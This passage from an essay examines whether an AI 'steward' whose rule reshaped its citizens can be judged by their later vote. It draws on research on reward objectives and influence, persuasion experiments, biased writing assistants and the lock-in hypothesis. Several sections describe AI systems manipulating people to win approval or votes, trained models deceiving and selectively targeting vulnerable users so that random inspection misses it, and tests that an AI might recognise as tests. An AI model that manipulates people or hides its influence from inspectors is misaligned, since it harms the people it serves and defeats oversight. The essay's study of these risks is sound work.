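| Initial reward | The person at the start | A fixed charter | Can lock in old values |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, while the AI plans only one step ahead | A steward that seeks only today's approval | Allows quick tricks and rules out long-term planning |
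| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | A panel estimates what the town would have thought without a steward | Gives up on helping people improve their values |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, whose judgements must develop as they would have without the AI | Continuous approval and a ban on changing opinion | Can permit little or nothing |
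| Privileged reward | One chosen way of judging | A fixed standard, such as Nussbaum's list | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every way of judging the person could come to have | A veto for every outlook | Can permit only inaction |

Final reward keeps rising as the person becomes more enthusiastic, but in a real vote among 100 people, a steward that needs a majority gains nothing from a 52nd vote. At the start of the mandate, 65 of the town's adults want the councils and 35 do not, so to keep the allocation the steward has to win over 16 of the 65 or their successors. If keeping it required 67 votes, the steward would have to win over 32. That higher threshold makes the vote harder to win by influence, but it also gives a steward that is good at changing people a reason to change twice as many.

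Continuous approval can reward unwanted influence even when a person's old and new selves agree. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person prefers that the AI do nothing, both before and after it changes her. Her original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Her changed self scores everything 20 points higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, whereas influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. So the AI influences her although neither self wants it to. A steward that depends on a monthly poll could gain in the same way from a population that gives everybody high marks.

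A fixed charter avoids rewarding the steward for making people more generous, since only the founders' judgement counts. But it can lead the steward to obstruct any change of mind. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later returns to his other outlook by chance, an AI following initial reward shows him conspiracy theories until he believes them again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In their subtler example, from a cooking game, a player likes delivering plates and would come to enjoy delivering onions if he tried it, so the robot blocks him from ever picking one up. A steward whose charter records that residents want quiet streets might similarly refuse a trial street market, because people who went might want more.

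Following the charter can also make people unhappy with the result it specifies. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI serving this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps him at it because his original self would have approved. The founders of a mandate might be just as wrong about what it is like to live in the town they asked for.

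Judging the steward by what people would have thought without it avoids locking in the founders' opinions, but it doesn't solve Derek's problem. Without the AI he would never have become a poet and would still want to be one, so under this rule too, the AI should make him one. The rule would also mean judging the steward by the prejudices the town would have kept without it, even if the residents were glad to have lost them.

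### Why the strictest rules can permit only inaction

Most of these objectives can lead the AI to choose a policy that is worse than doing nothing, as judged by some set of preferences the person might develop. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to prevent this. It allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable θ. From these policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one θ without getting worse under another.

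This rule still allows some influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. If the AI encourages cooking, the Taylor who becomes a cook is delighted and the Taylor who would have become a teacher is less pleased, but all three possible Taylors, including the one who stays stuck, agree that it is better than staying stuck. The same is true of teaching, so the AI may push Taylor toward either career, even though the three disagree about which outcome is best.

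For Bob, however, the only permitted policy is to leave him alone. The original Bob gives every conspiracy theory −100 and every quiet step 10, so any policy that shows him a theory scores lower with him than doing nothing. The conspiracy theorist he would become would rather see them all, but can't override the original Bob's objection. Constrained real-time reward also permits only inaction, because showing Bob anything changes how his judgements develop.

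A steward would face such objections constantly. Someone in the town could come to think that land should stay as it was in 1950, or that only prayer should decide where buses go. Any outlook that the steward's policies could produce counts as reachable and has a veto. The better a steward is at changing people, the more outlooks it can produce, and the stricter the rule becomes. The ban on changing opinion has a similar effect, since curing a common disease would presumably change what people want to do with their lives.

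Inaction is also unsafe if the town needed a steward because of an emergency. A rule that forbids the steward to act gives up the benefits for which the society accepted the risk. Carroll and colleagues say that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, people should reconsider whether to build it at all. This seems right for a steward, but a society that still wants one will have to decide for itself which kinds of influence to allow.

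Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from this need in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI designers should regulate how a system affects the development of people's preferences, as well as whether it satisfies their current ones. In their view, people's values should remain coherent as they develop, rest on good evidence and be ones people endorse on reflection, with limits on manipulation. They also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values. These layers would distinguish the townsman who changed his mind only about means from the neighbour who changed one of her ends, a difference that a single θ would hide.

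Under their approach, the town would check how opinion was changing throughout the mandate instead of relying on one vote. But whoever does the checking would have a lot of discretion in deciding what counts as coherent or as good evidence. Kanwal and Tran also review research showing that how people are asked about their preferences, including the wording and order of questions, helps to form those preferences. A steward that ran the monthly survey would therefore have another way to influence the answers.

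### Four reasons a steward might change people

The model's definition of influence covers any change in θ, whatever the cause. An AI rewarded only for acting at random may change people by accident, and Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence too. They defined influence this broadly because accidental changes can also do harm. For a mandate, it still helps to separate four cases, because they call for different remedies.

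A steward may try to win the final vote by closing the local history museum in its last year, because visitors come out feeling warmly about the councils. If the society wanted an honest verdict, this steward is misaligned, meaning it pursues something other than what people wanted from it. It need not have rebelled, because its designers may have given it this goal by rewarding it for the result of the vote.

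The steward may also shape people as a means to another goal. Suppose its task is to reduce traffic, and it finds that residents who take up gardening make fewer trips, so it fills the schools and the local news with gardening. It would do this even if no vote were coming, and reducing traffic is what the town asked for. The fault is that the goal didn't specify which changes to people were off limits. Most people would call this a milder misalignment, though the effects could be just as large.

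In the third case, the steward changes people as a side effect. It runs the buses well, and residents get used to not having councils, though nobody planned it. None of this requires misalignment. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, an online post about how AI systems may alter human values, makes the related point that AI assistants could unintentionally narrow people's tastes by trying to predict what they want. A researcher replying to the post thinks it is important to separate such accidents from influence that the system's objective rewards. He adds that even an entirely benevolent designer would face the problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes in people's values are legitimate.

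Finally, a steward may sincerely try to teach residents who it thinks are mistaken about what the councils cost, by showing them the accounts in the hope that they will change their minds. This is deliberate influence, but it doesn't depend on misalignment, and a good teacher does the same. The steward could still be wrong about the accounts or overlook figures that favour the councils.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the steward would do if the influence lost it votes. Suppose an accurate school course on how councils worked would lose it 10 votes. A steward seeking votes would drop the course, but a sincere teacher would keep it. A steward trying only to reduce traffic would decide based on how the course affected traffic. Showing that the influence was a side effect would require evidence that the steward would continue its policy even when the policy made people miss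 the councils. These tests are hard to run on a real government, but designers could run some of them on an AI system before giving it a mandate, provided that it didn't recognise them as tests.

A perfectly aligned steward would rule out the first case, and also the second if its goals were complete. The other two would remain, and over thirty years they could be enough to decide the vote. So evidence that a steward meant well would make the result more trustworthy, but it wouldn't show that the town would have voted the same way if it had never had a steward.

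### Preparing Micronesia for a plebiscite

Human administrators have sometimes planned to change the voters who would later judge their rule. After the Second World War, the United States governed most of the islands of Micronesia, in the western Pacific, as a United Nations trust territory. It had agreed to lead the islands towards self-government or independence, taking account of their people's freely expressed wishes. But in April 1962, President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 145 made it American policy to bring the territory into a permanent relationship with the United States.

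The following year Kennedy sent a mission under the economist Anthony Solomon to work out how. Among other things, the mission considered what minimum programme of spending would secure a favourable vote in a plebiscite. Its *Report by the U.S. Government Survey Mission to the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1963), usually called the Solomon Report, recommended holding the vote in 1967 or 1968, after several years of heavier investment. The mission didn't expect the money to produce lasting economic growth, so it wanted people to vote while the new projects still impressed them, before they were disappointed. It also proposed a more American curriculum and patriotic rituals in schools, more scholarships to American colleges, and visits to the United States for Micronesian leaders.

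In terms of the four cases, the planners were seeking the vote. The timing makes sense only as a way to win. If they had wanted to find out what Micronesians thought of American rule, they would have held the vote after any disappointment had set in. Some of the planners may also have believed that the islanders would be better off as Americans, and the schools and clinics were useful whatever the motive for building them.

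Kennedy died six weeks after the mission reported, and no plebiscite took place in 1967 or 1968. Much of the spending went ahead, though it is hard to say how much was due to the report. Congress had already raised the yearly ceiling from $7.5 million to $17.5 million, and by the early 1970s the territory was receiving more than $50 million a year. Hundreds of Peace Corps volunteers arrived from 1966 on, many of them to teach.

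The territory eventually split up, and its parts voted separately. In 1975, about 79 per cent of voters in the Northern Mariana Islands chose to become an American commonwealth, which is close to what the planners had wanted. The other islands insisted on free association, in which they govern themselves, receive American money and leave their defence to the United States. In 1983, about 79 per cent of voters in the Federated States of Micronesia approved such an agreement, as did about 58 per cent in the Marshall Islands. Palau approved its own in 1993, after earlier votes repeatedly fell short of the three-quarters majority its constitution required.

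These results are only weak evidence that the plan worked. The Northern Marianas voted for union, but in an informal vote in 1961, before the spending rose, most voters on Saipan, the main island, had already favoured joining the United States through union with neighbouring Guam. Elsewhere, a decade or more of American money and schooling did not produce a vote for permanent union. The money and schooling may have made full independence look unaffordable, which would help explain why voters accepted free association, but nobody knows how they would have voted otherwise.

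The planners also had far less control than a steward would. From 1965 the islanders had an elected Congress of Micronesia, which set up its own commission on the territory's future and argued for free association instead of the closer union the United States proposed. The town whose steward had replaced its elected councils would have had no such body to argue for it.

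## What AI systems have been shown to change in people's opinions and understanding

The American planners in Micronesia could pay for schools and clinics, but they could not argue privately with every voter. An AI steward could do so any number of times. Researchers have measured how conversations with an AI change people's opinions, and how using one to write, get advice or work affects people. None of the systems they studied governed its users, so any conclusion about a steward drawn from these results is an inference.

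### Arguing with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model was instructed to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with this position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that no AI had tried to persuade.

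Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's opinions by 8.3 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, more than those told to use other strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the person, for example by using their age, party and stated reasons, added less than half a point on average. So a steward's knowledge of each resident might add less to its persuasiveness than one would expect, although it would know far more about them than these models did. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

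*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. They ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued about UK policies. Randomly chosen members of the public could earn a £10 bonus for persuading, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on the 0–100 scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

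| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It replied within a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

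Effects of this size could decide a vote. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. If 48 per cent of the town's 65 council supporters switched, the steward would gain 31 votes, and it needs only 16. But the debaters had chosen the issues on which they expected to be most persuasive, and people may hold firmer views about losing their council than about a policy they have rarely considered.

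Most of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the later experiments rate the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to a children's charity. The AI had raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers had raised them by 7, but neither effect was detectable when people received another £1 about four and a half months later.

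A steward trying to win votes would therefore do best to talk to residents shortly before polling day. A long gap between its last attempt to persuade them and the vote would remove much of this kind of influence, but not the effects of habit or schooling.

### Suggestions that change the writer

An AI that helps people write can influence their opinions without arguing with them, so they may not notice the influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

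A larger study, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, tested autocomplete that suggested biased ways to continue a sentence. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, describes two experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes moved towards the AI's position after the task. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news aggregator Particle.news puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 in its summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. This is the immediate effect, and it may fade as the effect of conversation does.

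Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own attitudes. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments for the same position did. The researchers' explanation is that people in effect write the biased view themselves, and expressing a view can lead a person to adopt it.

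That explanation is incomplete if, as Particle.news reports, attitudes also moved among people who didn't accept the suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), based on interviews with 19 writers, suggests another possible reason, that people who write with an AI spend less effort coming up with ideas and more evaluating the AI's. A writer who rejects a suggestion has still spent time thinking about the AI's idea, and may never think of one of her own. In the town, a resident drafting a letter about the new bus depot might reject three suggested sentences about cost and send a letter entirely in her own words, without ever considering who should decide where depots go.

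Warning participants about the autocomplete's bias, before or after the task, did not prevent the shift. Colburn calls influence covert if it works only while the person is unaware of it. Participants did not notice the autocomplete's influence, but if it also works on people who know about it, it is not covert in this sense. The experiments don't quite settle whether it does, because someone can know that an assistant is biased and still believe it has not affected her.

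AI assistance can also change the written record of what people think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from a leading AI model, and other people rated the results. The AI's help distorted how readers saw the writers and their opinions. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the assisted versions. If the town's residents wrote their letters and petitions with the steward's help, even these records could misrepresent what they had once wanted.

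### When people approve of a distortion

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested whether language models act on the influence incentives described in the last section. Models trained to earn approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving well with everyone else.

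Selective manipulation is hard for an inspector to find. Suppose 2 of the town's 100 adults are vulnerable and the inspector reads the steward's conversations with 10 adults chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes neither vulnerable adult is 90/100 × 89/99, or about 81 per cent. Their two votes would still matter in a close result. The users in this experiment were simulated, so it shows what training for approval can teach a model, but not how often real people would be manipulated.

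*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had an AI classify the conversations. It looked for three kinds of risk: that a user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let Claude make decisions that ought to express the user's own values. The paper calls these effects disempowering.

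Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those about software. Users mostly asked for the responses they got, such as confirmation of a suspicion, a judgement on a partner or a drafted message, and they seldom objected to them.

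Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a false belief, and most of those users went on believing it. The share was well below average when users had acted on the AI's judgement against their own values. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the classifier often identified these users by their expressions of regret. Still, the ratings suggest that people's approval depends on whether they have noticed that something went wrong.

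A resident who believes a false story about bribery in the old councils might vote for the steward as sincerely as these users gave a thumbs-up. But people who rate conversations are not typical of all users, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question.

Developers often train a second AI, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores to reward a chatbot. They don't normally train the chatbot directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that had been given Anthropic-style training to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the full set of replies. So rewarding a chatbot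 with these scores would neither make the problem much worse nor reliably correct it, at least for prompts like these.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

People also influence AI systems, because developers train the systems on what people write and prefer. This feedback loop doesn't require the AI to want anything, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it can lead a whole population to settle on a false belief that later evidence can't dislodge.

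In the model, a group of people and one AI adviser all try to estimate an unknown number. For the town, this could be the yearly cost of the old councils. Each of the 100 residents keeps receiving imprecise evidence of her own. In every round, the AI summarizes the residents' current opinions, and the residents combine the summary with their own evidence. They treat the summary as an independent source, although it already contains their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then collects their updated opinions and counts that evidence again.

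Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each resident's opinion and λ₂ the weight each resident gives to the AI's summary, where a weight of 1 means accepting the source's stated confidence in full. If both weights are 0.2, one unit of the AI's confidence adds 0.2 units to each resident's, and the AI then takes back 0.2 of that from each of the 100 residents, for a total of 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 units. After a second trip round the loop, the original unit has become 16. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't offset this growth, so the group becomes more and more certain of an estimate that depends on chance errors in the first few rounds. If both weights are 0.05, each trip turns one unit into a quarter of a unit, and everyone eventually finds the right answer. With 100 residents, lock-in occurs when 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1.

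Weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet this condition, which makes lock-in look easy. A larger town would seem to need even less trust, but Qiu and colleagues note that people probably give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of knowledge outside the loop also work against lock-in. The model also requires a question with a right answer, so it could describe how a town comes to be wrong about what its councils cost, but not whether the town is wrong to prefer quiet meetings to noisy ones.

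Experimental evidence supports one half of the loop, in which a biased AI changes people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and in 0.3 per cent where it agreed. Using the biased AI also made their own judgements more biased. But people have little reason to defend an opinion about unfamiliar faces, so they may change it more easily than a political opinion.

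Qiu and colleagues simulated the whole loop, using a small language model to play 100 people with different opinions on a political or social question. The model also played an authority that summarised these opinions and reported back. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four questions converged near one end of the range. This shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. It is weak evidence about people, who may change their opinions less readily than a language model instructed to trust an authority.

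Qiu and colleagues also examined a year of messages from 167,062 real users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT. If the loop were operating, the range of ideas in the messages should narrow over time, and faster after each switch to a version trained on newer data. The results were mixed. For morality, politics and religion, the range narrowed among users of GPT-4 but widened among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version switches they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards narrowing, but only two were statistically significant.

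Qiu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary, and something else may have changed at the same time as the versions. A more basic limit is that the measure records which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them. People in a town could therefore talk only about the steward's buses and still disagree bitterly about them.

### Losing the knowledge to choose otherwise

A steward could also change the result of a vote without changing anyone's opinion about how a town should be run. A townswoman might believe as firmly as ever that residents should decide how to spend the budget. But she may have lost the knowledge she needs to act on that belief, so that she can't tell from the accounts that the steward has moved money away from her part of town, picture how a council would have handled it, or serve on one herself.

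*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which doctors' skill declined after their centres introduced AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after it came into routine use. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after.

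The review treats this as an early signal because the study did not assign doctors to the AI at random. Differences in patients or season between the two periods may have affected the result. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover their skill after working without the AI again. But if the AI did cause the decline, it reduced experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth within months.

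A decline like this would distort any comparison made at the end of a steward's mandate. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30 per cent of examinations when they use the AI. A hospital that compared this with their original performance would conclude that the AI adds 1.6 percentage points. If it instead compared this with their unaided performance after the decline, it would conclude that the AI adds 7.6 points, and would be much more reluctant to give it up. The second figure is correct for a hospital deciding what to do next, but 6 of those points are damage the AI has done. Similarly, a town that gave an inexperienced council a trial year could find that it ran the buses badly, and conclude that the steward had been right to replace the old council.

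Good results during the mandate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a town can have excellent services whether or not its residents understand how to run them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) includes a pilot in which students scored substantially higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they couldn't. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the pilot can't show how much of the gap the AI caused. It does illustrate why performance with AI and understanding without it need separate tests.

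Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who have forgotten how to navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. On their account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. The town would probably be fine if everyone forgot how to draw up a bus timetable by hand. It would be worse off if nobody could tell whether the timetable served the whole town, because residents would then have to ask the steward whether it was treating them fairly.

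Some of this knowledge is hard to keep in an archive. A handbook can record the rules of a council meeting, but an experienced chairwoman also knows when to let an angry resident finish, which official will answer a direct question, and how long a compromise over a road usually takes. People mostly learn this by working with someone who already knows it. If the last councillors retire early in the mandate and nobody replaces them, the town could keep every handbook and still have to relearn all this.

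The loss can produce either kind of entrenchment. In the hard form, residents know what they have lost but may keep the allocation because they expect several years of bad decisions while a new council learns. In the soft form, they see no reason to restore the council because they don't know what it could do for them. Training new councillors would help with the first problem, but residents with the second would have no reason to ask for it.

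### From months to decades

Nobody has measured how an AI affects a society's values over decades. Most of the experiments measured opinions within minutes. The longest follow-up described here typically took place ten months after a single conversation, and a thirty-year mandate is 36 times as long.

Even the persuasion results, which are the most precise, are consistent with very different forecasts. Suppose a steward has a persuasive conversation with every resident once every ten months. If the 1.9 points left over from each conversation never faded any further and added up, 36 conversations would move opinion by 68 points out of 100. If each remainder disappeared before the next conversation, opinion on polling day would reflect at most the last one. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

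The rate of fading gives some reason to think that effects could accumulate. If an effect lost 60 per cent of its strength every month, only about a ten-thousandth would remain after ten months. About 14 per cent actually remained, so whatever survives the first few weeks may fade slowly. However, this comparison combines experiments that used different models and issues, and people might also stop listening to an argument after hearing it 35 times.

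It is also unclear how much of the measured change concerned values. The AI systems were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts, so many participants may have changed their minds only about how to achieve what they wanted, like the townsman who still cared about affordable housing. Changing someone's values may take much longer than a fourteen-minute conversation, or it may require other influences, such as the schools and daily routines that shaped East Germans' views on redistribution.

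Other features of the experiments could lead readers to underestimate a steward's influence. The participants were paid to give an AI a few minutes of attention, which is difficult to get from people in ordinary life. A steward that handled people's housing, schooling and medical appointments would have their attention all the time. The participants could also hear afterwards from newspapers, friends and politicians who disagreed with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies building persuasive AI could tilt a public debate by choosing which positions their systems argue for. A steward could do the same by declining to argue for the councils. Residents who wanted the councils back would then have to make the case themselves, at a rate of 54 words every minute and a half.

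The evidence on skill requires less extrapolation in one respect. The Polish doctors had years of experience, and the study measured how much of their skill they had lost. The town's younger voters have no such experience, so we don't need a thirty-year study to know that they would be starting from nothing.

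## Whose judgement counts, the earlier society's or the later one's

Even if researchers could measure exactly how thirty years under a steward had changed the town's opinions, the residents would still have to decide which opinions to go by. When the mandate began, 65 of the town's 100 adults wanted the councils, and when it ends, 80 want to keep the steward's allocation. The earlier society chose the mandate and formed its opinions before the steward could influence them, but the later society knows what the steward's rule is like and has to live with the result.

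If the town stays the same size, the 48 voters who came of age under the steward have replaced 48 founders who died, and the other 52 belong to both the earlier society and the later one. A theory of how one person should treat her own changing values might apply to those 52, but extending it to a town where nearly half the people are different requires a further argument.

### Moral learning

People learn about right and wrong, and this changes what they value. Hardly anyone in a democracy would now take the vote away from women, and nearly everyone who opposes doing so grew up where women could vote. Women sometimes gained the vote against the wishes of the existing voters. In April 1990, the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the last Swiss canton to exclude women from cantonal votes, again refused to admit them, and Switzerland's Federal Court overruled them that November. If we discounted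 every opinion that a reform had helped to form, we would have to ignore what many of the canton's residents now think and defer to the men who voted in 1990.

A defender of the earlier society could reply that such reforms mostly corrected factual mistakes. A man who opposed votes for women because he thought they couldn't follow politics would have changed his mind, by his own standards, if he had looked at the evidence. But another man might have wanted husbands to speak for their households, and no fact about women's abilities would contradict that. If his grandchildren are right to reject his view, they have better goals than he did, as well as better information.

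The founders also never considered many of the questions the later society faces. If medicine in the twentieth year lets people live to 120, the town will need rules about who inherits houses and when. The founders' opinions on this would be guesses, because none of them had seen people live that long.

Holding people to old values is itself a form of entrenchment, as with the robot that kept a player from ever trying onions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who exist to serve ants, as an analogy for AI far more intelligent than its makers. In one version, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and may not alter it. They occupy the galaxy to keep the ants safe but leave the ants on Earth, because moving them would change their hills. Conitzer suggests that the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even if this meant living in slightly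 different hills. A mandate that treated the town's councils as sacred could also block a change that the founders themselves would have welcomed.

The founders were not free of influence either. They grew up with councils, and in von Weizsäcker's model the habit weight of 4 favoured the councils then as it favours the allocation now. Their only advantage is that the steward had not yet shaped them. That still matters, because the parents, teachers and newspapers that did shape them had many different aims, and few of them stood to gain from this decision.

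### When people would approve of anything

Holton's worry about wants that adapt without limit also supports counting the earlier society's judgement. Suppose the founders can install a steward that allocates land by need, by auction or by lottery. They have a reliable forecast that 80 of 100 voters will approve of whichever method they choose. The forecast is the same for all three, so the founders have to choose on some other basis, most obviously their own values.

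Real people don't adapt to everything, so their approval rules out some policies. But a series of small changes can add up to a large one even if people adapt only a little at a time. In the fifth year, the town might let the steward decide where roads go. Ten years later it might hand over the schools, then the courts, and finally the right to decide which subjects residents may raise in public. At each stage, a majority of the residents at the time approves after thinking about it. Under von Weizsäcker's standard, a step is an improvement if people welcome it when it is taken, so the town has improved throughout. Yet the founders might have rejected everything after the roads.

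The founders could complain that nobody asked the town to compare the last stage with the first. The later society could reply that the same is true of most moral progress, since few people in 1700 would have accepted everything that a modern democracy permits. Both histories are a series of steps that were each approved, so we can't tell which one is progress from the number of steps or the approval at each.

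### The nobleman who tried to bind his later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him and wants her to think of a husband without them as someone else. In middle age he does change his mind, and he tells her that he releases her from the promise.

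Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel bound to refuse. On the view of personal identity he explores, a person's survival over time consists in bodily continuity and psychological connections such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These connections can be strong or weak. He compares asking whether a person has survived with asking whether a nation survived the Norman Conquest. Once we know how far the nation's people and institutions continued, there is no further fact to discover. If the connections between the young socialist and the middle-aged landowner are weak enough, the wife may think she made her promise to her husband's earlier self, and that his later self can't release her from it.

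Parfit distinguishes this case from that of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. Addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, so the friend can ignore his begging without supposing that the smoker has become someone else. The Russian is of sound mind when he changes his opinion, and the town's 80 voters may be too.

The founders could copy Parfit's Russian by asking a court to restore the councils after thirty years, whatever the residents then want. In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that Parfit applies one of his principles and neglects another. If an earlier self can't bind a later one by a promise, the young socialist has no right to give away land that only his later self will inherit. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, which weakens her commitment. Her husband will still have many of his old memories and traits, so he may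 keep some of his right to release her. Beck adds that the idea of successive selves, taken literally, would make her a widow, because the man she married would no longer exist.

Beck's objection is even stronger for a town. The landowner was once the young socialist, but the 48 younger voters were never founders. Parfit himself observes that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children. So the founders have little right to impose councils on these voters.

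The earlier society has a better claim against the steward, which bound only itself when it promised to give up its authority after thirty years. Parfit notes that nobody can release us from a promise to someone who has since died, such as a promise to help his children. On this reasoning, the steward should step down on the agreed date even if most residents ask it to ignore the date. The residents could still decide to give it a new mandate, but the steward could not treat their contentment as permission to stay.

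### "You'll be glad I did it"

People often justify a decision by predicting that they will be glad they made it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when this works. In one example, she has to choose between finishing a paper and seeing a film that evening. She realises she will be glad the next day if she works, so she decides to work. This is sensible because the benefits of finishing the paper are both a reason to work on it and the cause of her later gladness.

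Her other examples are less straightforward. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl considers having a baby. She can predict that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference would be perfectly reasonable, but that the girl should still wait. The preference would come from her love for a particular child, and she does not yet have a child to love.

Harman uses such cases to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and will be in at least as good a position to judge, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. Reasonable preferences, however, can change as people come to love different people or become different themselves.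 A stronger feeling later doesn't show that a choice is right either. Harman argues that a mother of four who can barely manage should not have a fifth child, even though she would be more intensely glad of the child than of having decided against one.

Suppose a townswoman met her husband in the steward's planning office, and they have a daughter. She is glad that the steward closed the councils, because otherwise she would have neither. Her gladness is reasonable, but it gave the founders no reason to close the councils. It is also irrelevant to the vote, since she will keep her husband and daughter whichever way the town decides. She could be glad of the past thirty years and want something else for the next thirty, which are what the vote is about. Gratitude for the lives the allocation gave them is therefore not a reason for residents to vote for it.

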